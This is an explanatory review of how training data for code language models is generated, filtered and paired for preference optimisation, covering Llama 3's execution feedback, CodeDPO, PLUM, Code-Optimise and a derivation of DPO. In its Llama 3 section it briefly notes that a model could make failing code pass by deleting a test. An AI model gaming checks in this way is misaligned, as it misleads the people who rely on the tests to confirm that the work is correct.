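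Unit tests can be better than a scoring model for picking an answer. *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of choosing one of ten answers to each HumanEval problem. Random choice gave 62.6% correct, and GPT-4's judgement of each answer gave 72.6%. Choosing the answer that passed the most unit tests, written by a Llama 3 model the team had trained for that purpose, gave 76.2%. GPT-4 was more accurate at calling a single answer right or wrong, but counting passed tests ranked the answers better. Alibaba's pipeline may have relied on a scoring model here because it has to handle many requests for which no test will run.

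Because most instruction data is short, the team mixed a small share of infilling examples into the fine-tuning data to preserve the base model's ability to handle long contexts. Code Llama's developers cut files at random points, but the Qwen team used a parser to remove complete units, such as the expression `total / len(numbers)` in `average`, because programmers tend to pause at such boundaries. The published infilling scores cover only the base models, so they do not show whether this worked.

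The last stage was DPO. For self-contained code, the team used generated tests to determine which answer in a pair was better. A version of `average` that returns 0 for an empty list would be preferred to the one above. For more complex code, a language model compared the two answers. The team collected all the pairs before training and added preference data from outside programming. It does not give the number of pairs. Before any training, the team removed text that shared ten consecutive words with a benchmark.

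### Scores before and after

Hui and colleagues test both the base and the instruction-tuned models, and the table gives the scores, in per cent, before and after all the tuning. MultiPL-E translates HumanEval's tasks into other programming languages. In CRUXEval, the model must work out a function's output from its input or the reverse, and the table gives the mean of the two scores.

| Size | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | MultiPL-E | CRUXEval |
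|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 → 57.3 | 47.1 → 43.7 | 24.7 → 49.6 | 29.1 → 30.9 |
| 1.5B | 36.6 → 66.5 | 58.6 → 59.4 | 41.1 → 56.7 | 39.2 → 41.5 |
| 7B | 53.0 → 84.1 | 62.9 → 71.7 | 57.5 → 76.5 | 56.3 → 65.9 |
| 32B | 60.4 → 87.2 | 68.2 → 75.1 | 63.9 → 79.4 | 66.0 → 79.3 |

(The 3B and 14B models are missing because the published tables repeat the 1.5B model's scores in some of their rows, evidently by mistake.)

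Tuning raised HumanEval+ scores by between 27 and 34 points at every model size. On MBPP+, the smallest model got worse and the 1.5B model barely changed. The MultiPL-E results show that the improvement extends to other programming languages, but MultiPL-E uses the same problems as HumanEval, so it is not independent evidence of a wider skill. CRUXEval is more informative because it tests whether a model can follow what code does. Tuning improved CRUXEval scores substantially for the two larger models but very little for the two smaller ones. BigCodeBench can't be used for the comparison because the base and tuned models were tested on different versions of it.

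The team ran ablations only on base training, so the total gain cannot be divided among the checklist, the first stage of fine-tuning, the infilling examples and DPO. In one ablation, four rounds of filtering web text raised the 1.5B model's average on HumanEval and MBPP from 41.6% to 46.8%. Another compared mixtures of code, text and mathematics. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of data quality, notes that the developers of The Stack v2, a large collection of open-source code, also did not measure what each of their filters contributed.

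### Llama 3 and a model's own code

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports more about what went wrong. The models with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved significantly when trained on code data from a larger, more capable model. The 405-billion-parameter model had no larger model to learn from, and in early experiments, training it on its own output did not help and sometimes made it worse.

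The team's remedy was execution feedback, which they used to build about a million training dialogues:

1. Llama 3 wrote programming problems inspired by random code snippets.
2. It solved each problem, explaining its reasoning in comments.
3. A parser and a linter (a tool that flags likely errors and poor style) checked the solution.
4. The model wrote unit tests, and the team ran them in an isolated environment.
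5. If any check failed, the model received the problem, the faulty code and the error message, and tried again.

Only dialogues that eventually passed every check went into the training data. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after revision. With `average`, for example, the model could respond to a division-by-zero error by adding a line to handle the empty list. But the model could also change its tests to suit the code. That is right when a test is wrong, but a model could also make `average` pass by deleting the test for the empty list.

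The argument for execution feedback is that running the program supplies information that the model did not have when it wrote the code. Meta does not report the 405B model's scores with and without this step, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The finding also seems to conflict with *SelfCodeAlign*, in which a 7-billion-parameter model improved greatly after training on its own answers, even those that had failed their tests. A likely explanation is that the smaller model was an untuned base model, so any training in answering requests could help it a lot. If the 405B model could already answer requests well, only training on better programs would have helped it.

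Execution is of little use for judging explanations or documentation, so the team used backtranslation for these. Llama 3 wrote a description of existing code, tried to recreate the code from the description alone, and then judged how closely the result matched the original. A description of `average` that omitted dividing by the number of items would lead to different code and get a low score. Backtranslation produced about 1.2 million of the 2.7 million synthetic code dialogues. The team also translated programs from common languages into less common ones, such as Python into PHP, and checked that the results compiled and ran. They report a significant improvement in the less common languages.

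### How a strict filter removes hard tasks

Meta's most useful result for designing a checklist comes from filtering answers that mixed prose and code, which could not always be run. An earlier Llama 3 model gave each answer one point for correctness and one for style, and the team kept only answers with both points. Unlike a weighted sum, this rule does not let good comments make up for a bug. But benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard requests. Scores recovered after the team revised the answers to the hardest requests until they passed.

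Later experiments found the same problem with test runs. Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeInstruct*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder base model on four sets of 500,000 examples from their collection:

| Examples chosen | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 77.8 | 70.1 |
| Failed all tests | 75.3 | 69.8 |
| Passed all tests | 78.4 | 70.4 |
| Full marks from an LLM judge | 80.5 | 71.4 |

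Selecting examples that passed the tests was almost no better than choosing at random. Selecting them by the judge's average score for meeting the requirements, logical correctness and edge cases did a little better, but its lead over random choice on HumanEval+ was only about four problems. The same Qwen model wrote the solutions and the tests and acted as judge, and it tended to rate its own work highly.

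Ahmad and colleagues point out that their test filter discards whole tasks rather than choosing the best of several answers to each task, so a hard task with a faulty test is lost. The effect can be large enough that training on wrong answers appears to work better than training on right ones. *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) reports an experiment with contest problems and answers from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on LiveCodeBench after training on 151,000 correct solutions, and 52.3% after training on the same number of incorrect solutions, because the incorrect solutions came from harder problems.

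*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone et al., 2025) isolated the effect of correctness by using the same 41,000 problems with two solutions to each, one that passed its tests and one that failed. A model from the AI company Cohere scored three points higher on pass@1, averaged over several benchmarks, when trained on the passing solutions instead of the failing ones. In a separate experiment, a training set with more hard problems beat one with more easy problems by six points, even though the solutions in both had to pass only 60% of their tests. Correct solutions therefore help, but filtering can easily hurt a model more by removing hard problems than it helps by removing incorrect solutions.

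The number of tests has a similar effect. Requiring a solution to pass two generated tests instead of one raised the average score by three points, but requiring three or four lowered it again and removed more of the hard problems. Improving the tests helped more than adding extra ones. When the test writer also saw a candidate solution and had to target its edge cases, the trained model scored three points higher than when the tests were written from the problem description alone.

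Faulty tests explain part of the loss. Gureja and colleagues had programmers examine the generated tests for 300 Python examples. Only 21% of the test sets were correct and complete, and another 53.6% were correct but missed important cases. About half of the solutions that failed the generated tests passed tests written by junior experts. With good tests, accepting solutions that passed 70% of them gave slightly better training data than requiring solutions to pass every test, but with weak tests the looser rule did slight harm by letting in more bad programs.

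### Where filtering pays off

Wang and colleagues' XCoder experiments come closest to the missing ablation of Alibaba's checklist. They scored each example by a weighted sum of the request's complexity and the number of generated tests that the answer passed, and skipped any example too similar to those already chosen. They trained Llama 3 8B on 40,000 examples at a time and tested it on LiveCodeBench. Random examples gave 11.5%, and choosing by complexity gave 13.3%. Adding the test score raised this to 15.0%, and skipping similar examples raised it to 16.5%. Random selection needed 320,000 examples to reach about the same level (16.8%). Because the score rewards complexity directly, it avoids the drift towards easy tasks that hurt Meta's first filter.

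Adding criteria to a quality score does not necessarily make it better at selecting training data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a composite score for records of coding agents at work, using the tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. With 500 records, a single measure of efficiency did as well as the composite. Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 records cut the model's prediction error by about 12.7%, whereas filtering cut it by less than 1%. At 2,000 records the benefit of filtering had grown to 3.6%, so filtering may matter more when there are more records to choose from. The experiments measured prediction error, and an agent with a lower error does not always complete more tasks.

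Whether a filter appears to improve coding performance can depend on the benchmark, even with over a million examples to choose from. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a strict filter that cut a general training set from 2.08 million examples to 1.145 million raised MBPP+ from 55.0% to 57.9% and the mean of six tests by one point, but lowered HumanEval+ from 73.8% to 67.6%, a loss of ten problems.

Filtering seems to help most when the teacher makes many mistakes. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on data for reasoning in mathematics, code and science, mostly with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. No method of filtering the teacher's answers gave a significant improvement. Choosing harder questions helped, and so did keeping up to 16 answers per question. A strong teacher probably gives few bad answers to familiar problems, so there is little to remove.

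*Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) generated training data about software projects that the model had not seen. Removing the filter on problems and answers lowered pass@1 by 16.1% and 7.0% on two large, complex projects, but by only 1.9% and 2.5% on two simpler ones. The model that wrote the data misunderstood how to use a project's functions more often in the complex projects, and without the filter those misunderstandings went into the training data.

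Checklists have also worked well for tasks that are hard to judge with unit tests. *3DCodeFactory* (2026) trained agents that create 3D content by writing code, and used a checklist to remove poor runs. Training on the filtered runs raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 53.0% to 70.1% on one benchmark. Even the unfiltered runs raised it to 63.9%, nearly two thirds of that gain. Human reviewers found that 87% of the runs the checklist rejected were defective, and that it caught 91% of the defective runs.

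## CodeDPO and training on pairs of better and worse programs

Preference optimisation keeps some of the programs that a filter would discard, because a wrong program is informative when paired with a right one for the same request. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from both programs, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cannot use the wrong one, since its loss can only raise the probability of the text in the training data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the DPO loss from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older and more complicated method that DPO was meant to replace.

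### From a preference to a loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a request $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

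Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

The next ingredient is the goal of training. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The older method looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

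The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its size. Without the penalty, the model could settle on a handful of answers that the reward function scores too highly.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation, and gathering the logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

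The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) minus $\log Z(x)$. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are identical, and $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal model for this objective.

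The optimum is therefore the reference model reweighted by reward. Suppose the reference model writes a correct program, which has reward 1, 20% of the time and a wrong one, which has reward 0, 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal model writes the correct program 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so more than 99.9% of the time.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible program. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

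$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the request and not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so the term cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, each program's reward comes down to $\beta$ times a log-ratio,

$$h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

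Maximising the probability of the recorded preferences then gives the DPO loss for a better program $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big).$$

Training needs only the probabilities of two fixed programs under two models. It requires no separate reward model and no new samples.

### One update and the role of beta

For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, a pair partway through training might have log-ratios of +2 for the better program and −3 for the worse one. The model then gives the better program about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model did, and the worse program about a twentieth. The margin inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.47.

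The gradient shows how hard this pair still pushes:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\text{margin})\, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The weight $\sigma(-0.5)$ is about 0.38. It was 0.5 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero, and it would be 0.62 if the programs were in the wrong order, with a margin of −0.5. If training could adjust the two log-probabilities directly, a step of size 1 would move each by $0.1 \times 0.38 = 0.038$. The log-ratios would become 2.038 and −3.038, and the loss would fall from 0.474 to 0.471. A real step changes the network's shared parameters, so it also affects the many tokens that the two programs have in common. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight, the model could degenerate.

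A larger $\beta$ turns the same change in probability into a larger margin. With $\beta = 0.5$, the log-ratios above would give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of only 0.08, so training on the pair would do little to move the model further from the reference. The original experiments used $\beta = 0.1$ by default.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same 0.5, so DPO can lower the probability of both programs, as Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) observed in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*.

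Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. People disagree about which summary is better, so it makes sense to model their preferences as probabilities. When programs are compared by running tests, however, the result is normally the same every time. The Bradley-Terry model can fit a preference that never varies only if the difference in reward is infinite. The loss therefore keeps falling as this difference grows, and the number of training steps becomes as important as $\beta$ in keeping the model near its reference.

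### How CodeDPO ranks programs and tests

DPO still needs a way to decide which program is better. In *CodeDPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model write both the programs and the tests, and used each to judge the other. They assumed that a test deserves more trust if many programs pass it, and a program deserves more trust if it passes many trusted tests. The scoring method resembles PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the importance of the pages linking to them.

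Every program and every test starts with a score of 1. In each round, the new scores are

$$s_t(c_i) = (1-d)\, s_{t-1}(c_i) + d \sum_{j\,:\,c_i \text{ passes } t_j} s_{t-1}(t_j),$$

$$s_t(t_j) = (1-d)\, s_{t-1}(t_j) + d \sum_{i\,:\,c_i \text{ passes } t_j} s_{t-1}(c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is a program, $t_j$ is a test, and $d$ controls how much of the old score the update replaces.

Suppose that the model writes three programs for the earlier `average` task, which should return 0 for an empty list:

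```python
# Program A
def average(n): return sum(n) / len(n) if n else 0

# Program B
def average(n): return sum(n) / len(n)

# Program C
def average(n): return sorted(n)[len(n) // 2]
```

A is correct, B crashes on an empty list, and C returns the median. The model also writes three tests:

```python
assert average([1, 2, 6]) == 3   # Test 1
assert average([]) == 0          # Test 2
assert average([1, 2, 9]) == 2   # Test 3
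```

Test 3 is wrong, because it expects the median. A passes Tests 1 and 2, B passes only Test 1, and C passes only Test 3. With $d = 0.5$, two rounds give these scores:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Program B | 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Program C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Test 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Test 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Test 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the second round, for example, A keeps half of its 1.5 and adds half of the combined score of Tests 1 and 2, which is $0.75 + 0.5 \times (1.5 + 1.0) = 2.0$. Counting passed tests would leave B and C tied at one each. The second round separates them, because two programs pass Test 1 and only one passes Test 3. (The sample code in the *CodeDPO* paper updates the tests before the programs in each round, so A would reach 1.75 and then 2.69. The order of the programs is the same.)

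Test 2 catches a real bug, but it scores lower than Test 1 because B fails it. Tests of unusual cases will often score too low for the same reason.

### When programs and tests share a mistake

The method works if the model's mistakes vary, since different wrong programs seldom produce the same wrong output. It fails if the model misreads the task the same way several times. For example, if B also returned the median and Test 2 were also a median test, `average([0, 1, 8]) == 1`, the two median programs would pass both wrong tests, and A would pass only Test 1.

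After one round, A still has a score of 1 and the median programs have 1.5 each. After two, the scores are 1 and 2.25. The *CodeDPO* experiments used ten rounds with $d = 0.85$, which would multiply the wrong programs' scores by 1.85 each round and leave them at about 470 times A's. DPO would then train the model to prefer the median programs. More rounds only widen the gap, because all the evidence comes from the same misunderstanding.

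Zhang and colleagues checked the ranking on HumanEval, where trustworthy tests exist. The rank correlation between a program's score and its true accuracy was 0.86. Counting passed tests gave 0.77, and checking only whether a program passed every generated test gave 0.61. This is good evidence that the scores help with scattered errors. But HumanEval's short, familiar functions are hard to misread, so the result may not hold for harder or vaguer tasks.

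### The CodeDPO data and results

The team used a list of concepts to turn about 100,000 open-source functions into tasks, much as in *SelfCodeAlign*. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote 15 programs and 15 tests for each task. To make correctness pairs, the team matched a high-ranked program with a low-ranked one and dropped tasks where the scores were too close. To make speed pairs, they assumed that the tests passed by the top program were sound, timed every program on those tests, and paired the fastest with the slowest. The published algorithm gives a program that fails a test a maximum time penalty, so some of the "slow" programs may be incorrect.

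The result was 93,000 correctness pairs and 21,000 speed pairs, for about $80. The two sets are compatible because a single reward can rank fast correct programs above slow correct ones, and both above wrong ones. The training loss also included a weighted SFT term on the preferred program.

Although the paper calls the data self-generated, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was not one of the eight models the team trained. The table gives the eight models' scores before and after training, in per cent. The first four are base models, and the other four had already been through SFT.

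| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 28.7 → 38.0 | 48.7 → 53.4 | 17.5 → 18.9 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 46.3 → 51.8 | 54.5 → 56.9 | 23.5 → 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 39.6 → 51.8 | 56.6 → 60.0 | 31.1 → 32.8 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 29.9 → 34.2 | 45.6 → 49.4 | 31.4 → 32.6 |
| Magicoder-CL 7B | 48.8 → 54.9 | 55.8 → 59.2 | 25.5 → 34.0 |
| Magicoder-S-CL 7B | 61.6 → 72.0 | 60.6 → 61.4 | 40.7 → 41.3 |
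| Magicoder-DS 6.7B | 53.7 → 62.8 | 64.0 → 68.9 | 37.1 → 38.7 |
| Magicoder-S-DS 6.7B | 68.3 → 76.2 | 66.7 → 70.9 | 42.9 → 43.7 |

CodeDPO raised every model's score by 4 to 12 points on HumanEval+ and by 1 to 5 on MBPP+. On DS-1000's data science problems, all but one model gained less than two points, and all eight got worse at the TensorFlow problems. On LiveCodeBench, Magicoder-S-DS improved from 48.1% to 53.1% on easy problems and from 10.7% to 16.3% on medium ones, but it still solved under 1% of the hard ones.

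Magicoder's developers reported 55.5% on HumanEval+ for Magicoder-CL, well above the 48.8% starting score here and slightly above the 54.9% that the model reached after CodeDPO. The before-and-after comparison is still fair if the CodeDPO team tested both versions the same way, but part of the gain may come from the model responding better to one particular prompt.

Generated programs also ran 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast after training on problems the model solved both before and after. The team did not train a model without the speed pairs, so it is unclear how much of the speedup came from those pairs.

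The ablations are more informative about the ranking. With DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the team changed only the rule for choosing pairs:

| Rule | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 28.7 | 48.6 |
| Two programs at random | 18.3 | 38.4 |
| Passes all tests or not | 29.9 | 48.8 |
| Most and fewest tests passed | 31.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeDPO scores | 38.0 | 53.4 |

Training on random pairs lowered performance badly, and it hurt Phi-2 even more, reducing its HumanEval+ score from 46.3% to 18.9%. Treating every generated test as correct brought almost no benefit, while using the CodeDPO scores on the same kind of material brought a gain of more than nine points. SFT on the top-ranked programs alone reached 35.4%, so much of the improvement comes from learning from good programs.

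Training on three quarters of the data gave nearly the same HumanEval+ score as training on all of it (37.8% and 38.0%). Generating 50 programs and tests per task instead of 15 did not change Phi-2's HumanEval+ score, but generating only five lowered it from 51.8% to 49.4%.

### PLUM and Code-Optimise

Two other systems from 2024 use programs written by the model being trained, so their pairs are on-policy data. *PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) took at most 1,500 requests from each of its existing instruction datasets. GPT-4 wrote a reference solution and tests for each request, and the team kept the tests only if the solution passed them. It did so for 64% of requests from OSS-Instruct and 42% from Evol-Instruct, whose requests are less clear. The model being trained then wrote 20 or more programs per request. Those that passed every test became preferred answers, and those that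 failed at least one became rejected answers. The team discarded programs that would not run at all, as well as any request with no passing program.

PLUM can use DPO or KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. With KTO and about 1,000 OSS-Instruct requests, CodeQwen1.5-Chat rose from 78.7% to 81.1% on HumanEval+ and from 67.2% to 69.0% on MBPP+. Magicoder-DS gained about five points on each benchmark.

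*PLUM* also tried replacing the model's own programs with programs from four other models. The average score was always lower, by between 0.2 and 3.9 points. For three of the four models trained, programs from a 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were less useful than programs from the 1.3-billion-parameter version. In another test, *PLUM* planted bugs in the model's own correct programs, by swapping arguments or shifting a loop by one, and used these as the rejected answers. All four models ended up below their starting scores. *SWE-smith* found that planted bugs make good repair tasks, but a model gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it would not have made.

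By this standard CodeDPO's pairs are second best, since they were written by a model other than the one being trained. CodeDPO makes up for this with about 75 times as many tasks as PLUM. For the five models that both teams trained, CodeDPO's scores are higher than PLUM's published scores on HumanEval+ in three cases and on MBPP+ in all five. However, the two teams sometimes report different scores for the same model before training, and no experiment has compared the two methods on the same tasks.

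For *Code-Optimise*, Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024) used 384 MBPP training problems with their existing tests rather than generated ones. They sampled 100 programs per problem from each model and kept problems with at least two passing programs and one failing one, which left 183 for the weakest model and 261 for the strongest. To time the programs reliably, they ran each one 50 times and repeated the measurement if it varied too much. In every pass through the training data, they drew a new random pair of programs for each problem so that the model did not memorise a few programs.

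Some of their models learned from pairs of a passing and a failing program, and others from a quick and a slow program that both passed. For the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, the pass@1 scores were:

| Training | MBPP (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 27.8 |
| SFT on the fastest quarter of passing programs | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| DPO, passing and failing | 34.1 | 33.2 |
| DPO, quick and slow | 33.5 | 32.6 |

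Training on pairs of correct programs, one faster than the other, improved correctness almost as much as training on pairs of a correct and an incorrect program. This is probably because the untuned model often added example calls, printed output or even another exercise after its answer. These extras take time to run, so the faster program tends to have fewer of them. Training on these speed-based pairs cut the median length of MBPP solutions from 223 characters to 116. Much of what DPO taught these base models may therefore have been to stop after writing the function.

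The effect on speed was small and uneven. Gee and colleagues report that running time fell by up to 6% on MBPP and 3% on HumanEval, but when StarCoder 1B was trained on both kinds of pair, its median HumanEval solution became 54% slower. *CodeDPO* reproduced the method and reports that HumanEval+ scores fell for six of eight models, which may reflect how few problems the method uses.

### Synthetic tests against real ones

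Tests are easy to generate, but some of them are wrong. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens and asked whether it matters. They used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model and APPS, a collection of interview and contest problems that comes with tests.

Predicting what a program should return is harder than writing an input for it, so a language model such as GPT-4o wrote only the inputs. The trained model then wrote ten programs, and the most common output for each input became the expected one. For the input `[1, 2, 9]`, programs A, B and C above would return 4, 4 and 2, so the expected output would be 4.

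A check against a reference solution found that 62.7% of these tests were valid, rising to 82.4% when GPT-4o wrote the programs used for the vote. Some of the invalid tests may have inputs that the problem does not allow, but many must come from the model's programs agreeing on a wrong answer. CodeDPO's ranking fails when programs share a mistake in this way, which seems to be common on contest problems. Jiao and colleagues found that the vote was more reliable when more of the programs agreed. This helps a pipeline avoid doubtful tests, but not those where nearly all the programs make the same mistake.

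With so many faulty tests, one might expect much worse training data. The results, in a version of DPO that also compares unfinished programs, were:

| Tests used to form the pairs | APPS (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Real | 16.9 | 22.9 |
| Synthetic | 17.4 | 23.4 |
| Synthetic, cut to the number of real tests | 14.8 | 21.1 |

The synthetic tests did slightly better than the real ones because each problem had about ten synthetic tests and only five real ones. When the numbers were equal, the synthetic tests left the model worse than before preference training. A single synthetic test is a poorer guide than a single real one, but ten together are more likely to include the case that exposes a bug.

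The comparison is weakened by its use of different selection rules. A preferred program had to pass all of the real tests, but only at least half of the synthetic ones, and clearly more of them than the rejected program did. This tolerance may account for some of the benefit and explain why extra tests helped here when Gureja and colleagues found that they could hurt. Their study required a solution to pass every test, so each additional test increased the chance that a faulty one would reject good code.

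The version trained with the better tests from GPT-4o had a small advantage at first, scoring 17.9% on APPS after one round of training. After two more rounds with new problems, both it and the version that relied on the model's own votes reached 19.1%.

### Pairs in which both programs fail or both pass

A preference label records only that one program did better than another. Whether either program is correct depends on the rules for forming pairs, and the four systems differ here:

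| System | Tests | Preferred program | If no program passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeDPO | Written by DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Ranks highest | Can still form a pair |
| PLUM | Written by GPT-4 | Passes all | Drops the task |
| Code-Optimise | Supplied with MBPP | Passes all, or is quicker | Drops the task |
| Pseudo feedback | Inputs from a model, outputs by vote | Passes enough, and clearly more | Can still form a pair |

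Suppose that B and C are the only programs. B crashes on an empty list but handles every other list correctly, while C computes the wrong quantity, so preferring B is reasonable. DPO's loss would only raise B's probability relative to C's, but CodeDPO's additional SFT term also trains the model to write B, including the crash. In the pseudo-feedback experiments with ordinary DPO, a program that passed seven of ten tests could be preferred if its partner passed none. This keeps a good example in the training data if the three failures come from faulty tests, but if they come from a bug, the model is trained to prefer a buggy program.

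Dropping such tasks is safer, but it removes the hardest ones, just as strict filters do in SFT data. Easy tasks disappear too, because no program fails them. Jiao and colleagues suggest this as one reason repeated rounds of DPO stop helping. As the model improves, fewer problems yield both failing and passing programs.

If no test includes an empty list, A and B can both pass and look equally good. A test that every program passes cannot wrongly rank one above another in CodeDPO's correctness data, because it adds the same amount to every score and CodeDPO discards ties. Speed pairs can still favour the program with the bug, because B skips the check for an empty list, does slightly less work than A, and may run faster on the available tests. Speed is a safe basis for a preference only when the tests are thorough enough to establish that both programs are correct.

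When tests cannot show which of two programs is better, the preference label needs another source. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained models to judge code using the versions before and after a developer's edit, and drafts paired with revisions by a stronger model that had criticised them. Each pair is labelled with the criterion on which one version is better, such as speed or security, rather than with a judgement of overall quality. Human judgement was slow in the same study, where three developers together spent an average of 23 minutes on each pair and still left between 15% and 40% of the tasks unsolved, depending on the criterion.

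## Six code preferences and what DPO adds to supervised training

Much of CodeDPO's improvement came from learning from good programs, which SFT can do without preference pairs. To look more closely at what DPO adds, Yin and colleagues trained the same models with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO, for each of six qualities a programmer might want in code.

### Six sets of pairs from one collection of problems

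The problems came from APPS. Its training half has few tests per problem, so the team used the 5,000 problems in its test half, which average about 21 tests each. They set aside 500 for evaluation. For the other 4,500, they took the human solutions that come with APPS and added ten from each of three models with 32 to 34 billion parameters. About 121,000 solutions passed every test. The team then built a separate set of pairs for each quality:

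- **Correctness** (3,868 pairs). A ranking like CodeDPO's picks the best and worst programs that compile, except that a test counts for more when few programs pass it. CodeDPO could not safely do this, because a generated test that most programs fail may simply be wrong.
- **Security** (3,145 pairs). The rejected program is a version with a planted vulnerability.
- **Code smells** (9,077 pairs). These are signs of poor structure or style. The team paired programs that Pylint, a code-checking tool, had flagged with clean ones.
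- **Speed** (3,358 pairs). The preferred program executes the fewest processor instructions, a steadier measure than running time.
- **Complexity** (3,392 pairs). The preferred program has the fewest independent paths through it.
- **Conciseness** (3,349 pairs). The preferred program has the fewest tokens.

The six models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and included a 6.7-billion-parameter Magicoder. Each generated five programs per test problem, and correctness is measured by pass@5. To count towards the scores for smells, speed, complexity and conciseness, a program must pass every test and also have the desired quality, which for the last three means beating the solution supplied with APPS. Security is measured on a separate benchmark, as the share of answers judged secure.

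### Mixed results from the second stage

A program that passes every test, or has no vulnerabilities or code smells, cannot be improved in that respect, so Yin and colleagues predicted that SFT on such programs would be enough for these three qualities. They expected DPO after SFT to help with the other three, because a faster, simpler or shorter program may always exist.

The table shows Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's scores in per cent. The last column shows how many of the six models did better, and how many did worse, after both stages than after SFT alone.

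| Quality | Original | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | Better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 20.8 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 25.8 | 0 / 5 |
| Security | 70.2 | 86.8 | 71.9 | 86.4 | 3 / 3 |
| Code smells | 18.0 | 23.6 | 23.0 | 22.6 | 0 / 6 |
| Speed | 18.4 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 4 / 2 |
| Complexity | 6.6 | 22.8 | 18.6 | 20.4 | 1 / 5 |
| Conciseness | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 18.2 | 4 / 2 |

The first half of the prediction holds up fairly well. Adding DPO never raised a model's correctness score, and it lowered every model's score for smells. It made almost no difference to security, changing no score by more than 0.9 points.

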